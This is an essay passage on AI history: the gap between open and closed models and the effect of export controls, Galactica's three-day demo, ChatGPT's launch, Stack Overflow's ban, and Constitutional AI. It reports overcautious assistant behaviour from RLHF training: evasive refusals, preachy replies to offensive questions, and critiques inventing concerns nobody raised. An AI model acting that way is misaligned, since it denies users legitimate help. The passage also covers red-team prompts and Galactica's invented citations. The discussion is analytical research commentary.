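Large data centres have also become more powerful. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could train 23 GPT-4-scale models every month.

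The method looks more promising for companies that already own many advanced chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteers who pool computers over the internet from large cloud companies that link their own data centres. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several sites, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds that developers could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites, though it expects them to build bigger single sites first. China could also link its data centres, though it would still need the chips to fill them. This is a more realistic version of Clark's idea than pooling ordinary computers.

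### The gap in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the best open models trail the best closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open model, he looked for the first public closed model with an equal or higher score and counted the days between the two releases:

| Open-weight model | Country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
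| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | US | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, because the lag grows until the next release. Other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month figure from Mozilla in September, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model scored 55 on a related index when the best closed model scored 58. Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do much of the paid programming work that made Anthropic rich.

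The controls haven't stopped Chinese AI from advancing, and four years after Clark's item, China has the best open models in the world. But nobody knows where Chinese laboratories would be without the controls, so a lag of three months doesn't show that the controls failed. It also doesn't show that China can do without American chips, since Chinese companies could rent them abroad throughout this period.

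Some of the progress may also depend on American models. US companies accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. If they are right, better protection of those answers should widen the gap. The Chinese commentator She Zongming replies in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences. The article also cites Moonshot's explanation that its previous model's gains came from original changes to the architecture. One release is weak evidence, especially since a laboratory could still be using answers it had collected earlier.

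Raschka adds that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. His measure also leaves out the compute each country has left after training its best model. Laboratories also need chips to serve users and run experiments, so China could be three months behind in scores and much further behind in what it has the compute to do with its models.

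## Galactica, ChatGPT and Constitutional AI: releasing models to the public

Within about a month in late 2022, three companies took different approaches to preparing language models for public use. Meta put Galactica online more or less as it came out of training, with warnings about its errors. OpenAI tuned ChatGPT with human feedback before releasing it. Anthropic published a method for replacing part of the human feedback with a model's own judgements.

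### Galactica's training and results

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) presented a language model as a remedy for information overload. Researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv in May 2022. The team hoped that the model could combine the contents of documents, while a search engine only points to them.

They trained models of five sizes, the largest with 120 billion parameters, for about four passes over 106 billion tokens of selected text. About 48 million scientific papers made up 83% of the tokens. The rest included computer code, encyclopedias, chemical formulas and protein sequences.

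In one test, the researchers gave the model the names of 434 well-known equations and asked for each in LaTeX, the notation scientists use to typeset formulas. Galactica got 68.2% right and GPT-3 49.0%. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, Galactica scored 20.4% and PaLM, with more than four times as many parameters, scored 8.8%. A version of PaLM that Google had tuned on LaTeX reached 33.6%. Galactica's results were good for 2022, but it still got nearly a third of the equations wrong, including nearly two thirds of those from economics.

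Galactica scored 26% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids false answers to questions about health, law and similar subjects. That beat OPT's 21%, but Taylor and colleagues concluded in the paper that carefully selecting the training text does not solve the problem. They left checking Galactica's output to future work and called such checking critical for any production use.

Galactica's developers put special markers around each reference in the training text so that the model could suggest a source for any passage. They tried identifying papers by code numbers and by titles, and chose titles because the predictions were more accurate, although the smaller models were more prone to invent titles. A title is ordinary text, so a model that writes plausible sentences can also write a plausible title for a paper that doesn't exist.

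### Three days online

Meta opened the public demo on 15 November 2022 and advertised that Galactica could summarise papers, write encyclopedia articles and solve mathematical problems. Within hours, scientists were posting its mistakes. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work he hypes* (Gelman, 2022) quotes an MIT Technology Review article reporting that Galactica made up papers, credited some to real researchers, and wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light.

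Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried the demo and found every answer "wrong or biased", though it "sounded right and authoritative". Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* also reports that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of an automatic filter. If so, Meta had blocked sensitive topics, including a large area of medicine, but not false statements.

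Meta took the demo down on 17 November, which protected casual users who might have believed a false answer. It did much less to address Black's larger fear, an era of "deep scientific fakes", because anyone could still use the model's code, as The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* pointed out.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica in the comments under Gelman's post. He called it a "super predictive keyboard" for scientists and complained that most critics had never tried it. He wrote that others had asked it for the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass and then blamed the tool, which he compared to banning kitchen knives because people can stab with them. Gelman answered that such prompts are a legitimate way to find a demo's weaknesses. He also recalled that LeCun had tweeted on launch day that Galactica would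 "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", which doesn't fit the description of it as a keyboard. The knife comparison is also weak, because a cook can see what the knife is cutting, but a reader of Galactica's articles often couldn't tell which sentences were false.

LeCun was more convincing when he defended the people involved. He wrote that the team had taken the demo down itself because it was distraught at the reaction, and some critics had accused his colleagues of bad intentions. The education company DeepLearning.AI took a middle position in a letter, *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*. It praised the research but would have preferred a more thorough assessment of benefits and harms before the demo.

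A year later, Ross Taylor, first author of Meta's paper, conceded much of this in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced. He wrote that his team of eight had been overstretched and had released a base model, one with no further tuning, "without checks". They had relied on four disclaimers about made-up content. They had also hoped to learn from the public demo what scientists would ask, partly so that they could use the questions for RLHF, which OpenAI had done before launching ChatGPT.

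Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the gap between public expectations and the state of the research had been too big. Meta made researchers fill in a form to get access to its next model, LLaMA, which leaked a week later. LeCun said Meta required the form because of the abuse over Galactica.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, two weeks after Galactica. It first trained a version on conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts, with suggestions from a model to help them, and then applied RLHF. OpenAI says in its launch post that it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, its earlier model for following instructions, with slight differences in how it collected the data. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test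 now*, OpenAI used recorded conversations between the trainers and the chatbot for the network that predicts ratings.

OpenAI's tuning method wasn't new, and the latest version of GPT-3 had already been tuned with human feedback. ChatGPT was new in that OpenAI had tuned it for conversation and let the public talk to it. In one of the launch examples, a user asks about a fault in some code. ChatGPT suggests a possible fix, adds that it is hard to say whether this is the problem, and asks for more details. Galactica's encyclopedia articles didn't allow this kind of exchange, so a user had less chance to correct a misunderstanding.

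Tuning a model for chat doesn't make its answers true, though. In issue 320, Clark tried one of his favourite tests on OpenChatKit, the open imitation of ChatGPT, asking how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model failed, which he attributed to its size. ChatGPT also made things up, a problem that OpenAI acknowledged at launch and described as challenging to fix.

ChatGPT nevertheless had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and by November 2023 it had 100 million a week. Galactica's demo had carried warnings too, so warnings can't explain why ChatGPT was received so differently. The tuning probably helped, and so did promising only a chatbot, though it is hard to say which mattered more. Meta had offered help with science, where an invented reference is a serious fault. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica made things up less than other models did,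 but the article gives no figures.

### Stack Overflow, Copilot and the commons

On 5 December, five days after ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. Users had already posted thousands, and too many were wrong. Volunteers often needed expertise and a careful read to spot the errors. If an answer takes one minute to generate and ten to check, one careless user can keep ten volunteers busy.

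In issue 312, Clark called this a "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by overusing it. He expected more such cases and compared them to the junk pages that spammers generate to rank highly on Google. He wrote that people were pouring "mine tailings into the common digital river". But he thought this was an awkward stage and that in a few years such systems "might be better than humans". He expected "wild implications" from that but didn't say what they would be.

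Clark had raised a related worry seven weeks earlier, in an item on GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, was then preparing a lawsuit. His legal complaint was that Copilot had learned from public code and reproduced some of it without the author's name or licence, so users couldn't comply with the licence because they hadn't seen it. He also argued that programmers who got their code from Copilot would stop visiting the open-source projects behind it, which would "starve" those communities. Clark took up the argument and added a second danger, that Copilot could "poison" the commons if people put its code back into public projects and lowered their average quality. Butterick later started a class action against Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

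The Stack Overflow ban is good evidence of poisoning. Stack Overflow (2022) first labelled the policy temporary, but kept it, dropped the label and applied the ban to all generative AI and to everything users write on the site except their own profiles. This bears out Clark's short-term prediction for one site, though the ban doesn't show how many bad answers got through.

A separate problem is that people may stop contributing to the commons, which moderators can't prevent with a ban. A programmer who gets a good private answer from a model has no reason to ask the question in public, so nobody else can find the answer. Clark's thought that later systems might surpass people is therefore only partly reassuring. With better models, more of the text that people paste into the commons would be correct, but people would also have more reason to leave.

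For the same reason, a fall in the number of posts would not confirm the prediction in issue 312, which was about too many bad answers. It would fit the warning in issue 307 better, though the damage would depend on which questions had disappeared. A site loses much more when new and difficult problems no longer get a public answer than when people stop asking questions it has already answered many times.

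### How Constitutional AI works

Human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, is expensive because crowdworkers have to rate thousands of answers, as Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI* (2023) emphasises. It can also reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic (2023) explains that when requests were unethical, crowdworkers often preferred evasive replies, and that an assistant which always says it can't answer would be harmless but useless.

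In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried to train an assistant that refuses harmful requests and explains why, without using any human labels of harm. Clark is not among the paper's 51 authors, but he had co-written two earlier Anthropic papers it builds on. One described the evasive assistant that the new method was meant to improve on, and the other supplied the human-written prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

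The method starts with a model that people have trained only to be helpful, and which will therefore help with almost anything. The first stage has the model correct itself:

1. The researchers give it a harmful request, such as one for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app (an invented one, in the paper's example).
2. They ask it to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
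3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. They repeat the last two steps, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time, until they have four revisions.
5. They train a fresh model on the original requests paired with the revised answers. They mix in ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

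The researchers used 182,831 harmful prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a model the rest.

The second stage resembles RLHF, except that a model judges which answers are less harmful. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a prompt, A and B. A separate "feedback model" reads both, along with a principle, for example that it should pick the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers then look at the probabilities *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> that the feedback model assigns to the two options and calculate

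preference for A = *p*<sub>A</sub> / (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>).

If the feedback model gives response A a probability of 0.6 and response B 0.2, the preference for A is 75%. Training on this percentage worked much better than recording only that A won, because the percentage shows how close the choice was. In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. Its preferences then came out close to 0% or 100% every time, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without a limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

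They trained a preference model on one such comparison for each harmful prompt and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used the model's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. People still judged what was helpful and wrote the principles and worked examples for the feedback model.

### The comparison with RLHF

To compare the assistants, crowdworkers talked to two models at once and picked the better answer to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. After the first stage, the constitutional model was more harmless than the purely helpful one but less so than an assistant trained with human labels of harm. After the second stage, it was more harmless than either, and it was less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness. It was also "virtually never evasive".

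However, the test favoured the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained the objection over one that dodged the question. The RLHF assistant had learned from older labels, collected without that instruction, which probably rewarded dodging.

A separate measure supports this reading. The researchers also used a model to estimate, on a fixed scale, how harmful each assistant's answers were, using 64 prompts and 256 answers to each. By this measure, the RLHF assistant kept getting less harmful throughout training, even though crowdworkers ranked it lower for harmlessness in the later stages, apparently because its answers were evasive. Anthropic's 2023 summary calls the constitutional method a "win-win" over standard RLHF, but the researchers would have needed to retrain the RLHF assistant on labels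 collected under the new instructions to establish that. Their result is still useful because it shows that a developer can get a harmless assistant that explains its refusals without paying anyone to label harm.

### Whose principles and whose mistakes

An obvious objection is that the method hides its makers' choices inside a model's judgements. The researchers admit that they picked the 16 principles ad hoc. After too much training, the assistant became preachy and told people who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", so the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, but it also meant that a few employees decided on the assistant's manners for every future user.

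Bai and colleagues reply that nobody can avoid such choices. An assistant trained with RLHF also follows principles, but they are implicit in tens of thousands of private labels that no one can read through and summarise. Constitutional AI states its principles in 16 sentences, which anyone can read and dispute. Bai and colleagues add that a wider group of people should rewrite the principles and adapt them to where and how a model will be used.

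This answer is good on the principles but weaker on the model that applies them. Reading the word "ethical" in a principle doesn't tell people what the feedback model will count as ethical. The critiques were also often inaccurate. In one example, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store. By the third revision, the assistant firmly advises against it and mentions food banks. The fourth critique then objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and the final answer no longer mentions the law.

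The revisions usually reduced the harm even when the critique was wrong. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness scores. That is reassuring about the results, but it weakens one of the paper's arguments for keeping the critiques, that they may make the model's reasoning more transparent. If the model revises just as well without a critique, the critique may not explain the revision.

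Bai and colleagues also warn that their method's main advantage, needing less human feedback, makes it easier for developers to release models that people have not thoroughly tested or observed, with unforeseen faults. The 16 principles were about harm, so they would probably have missed many of Galactica's invented references, which looked harmless until someone tried to find the papers.
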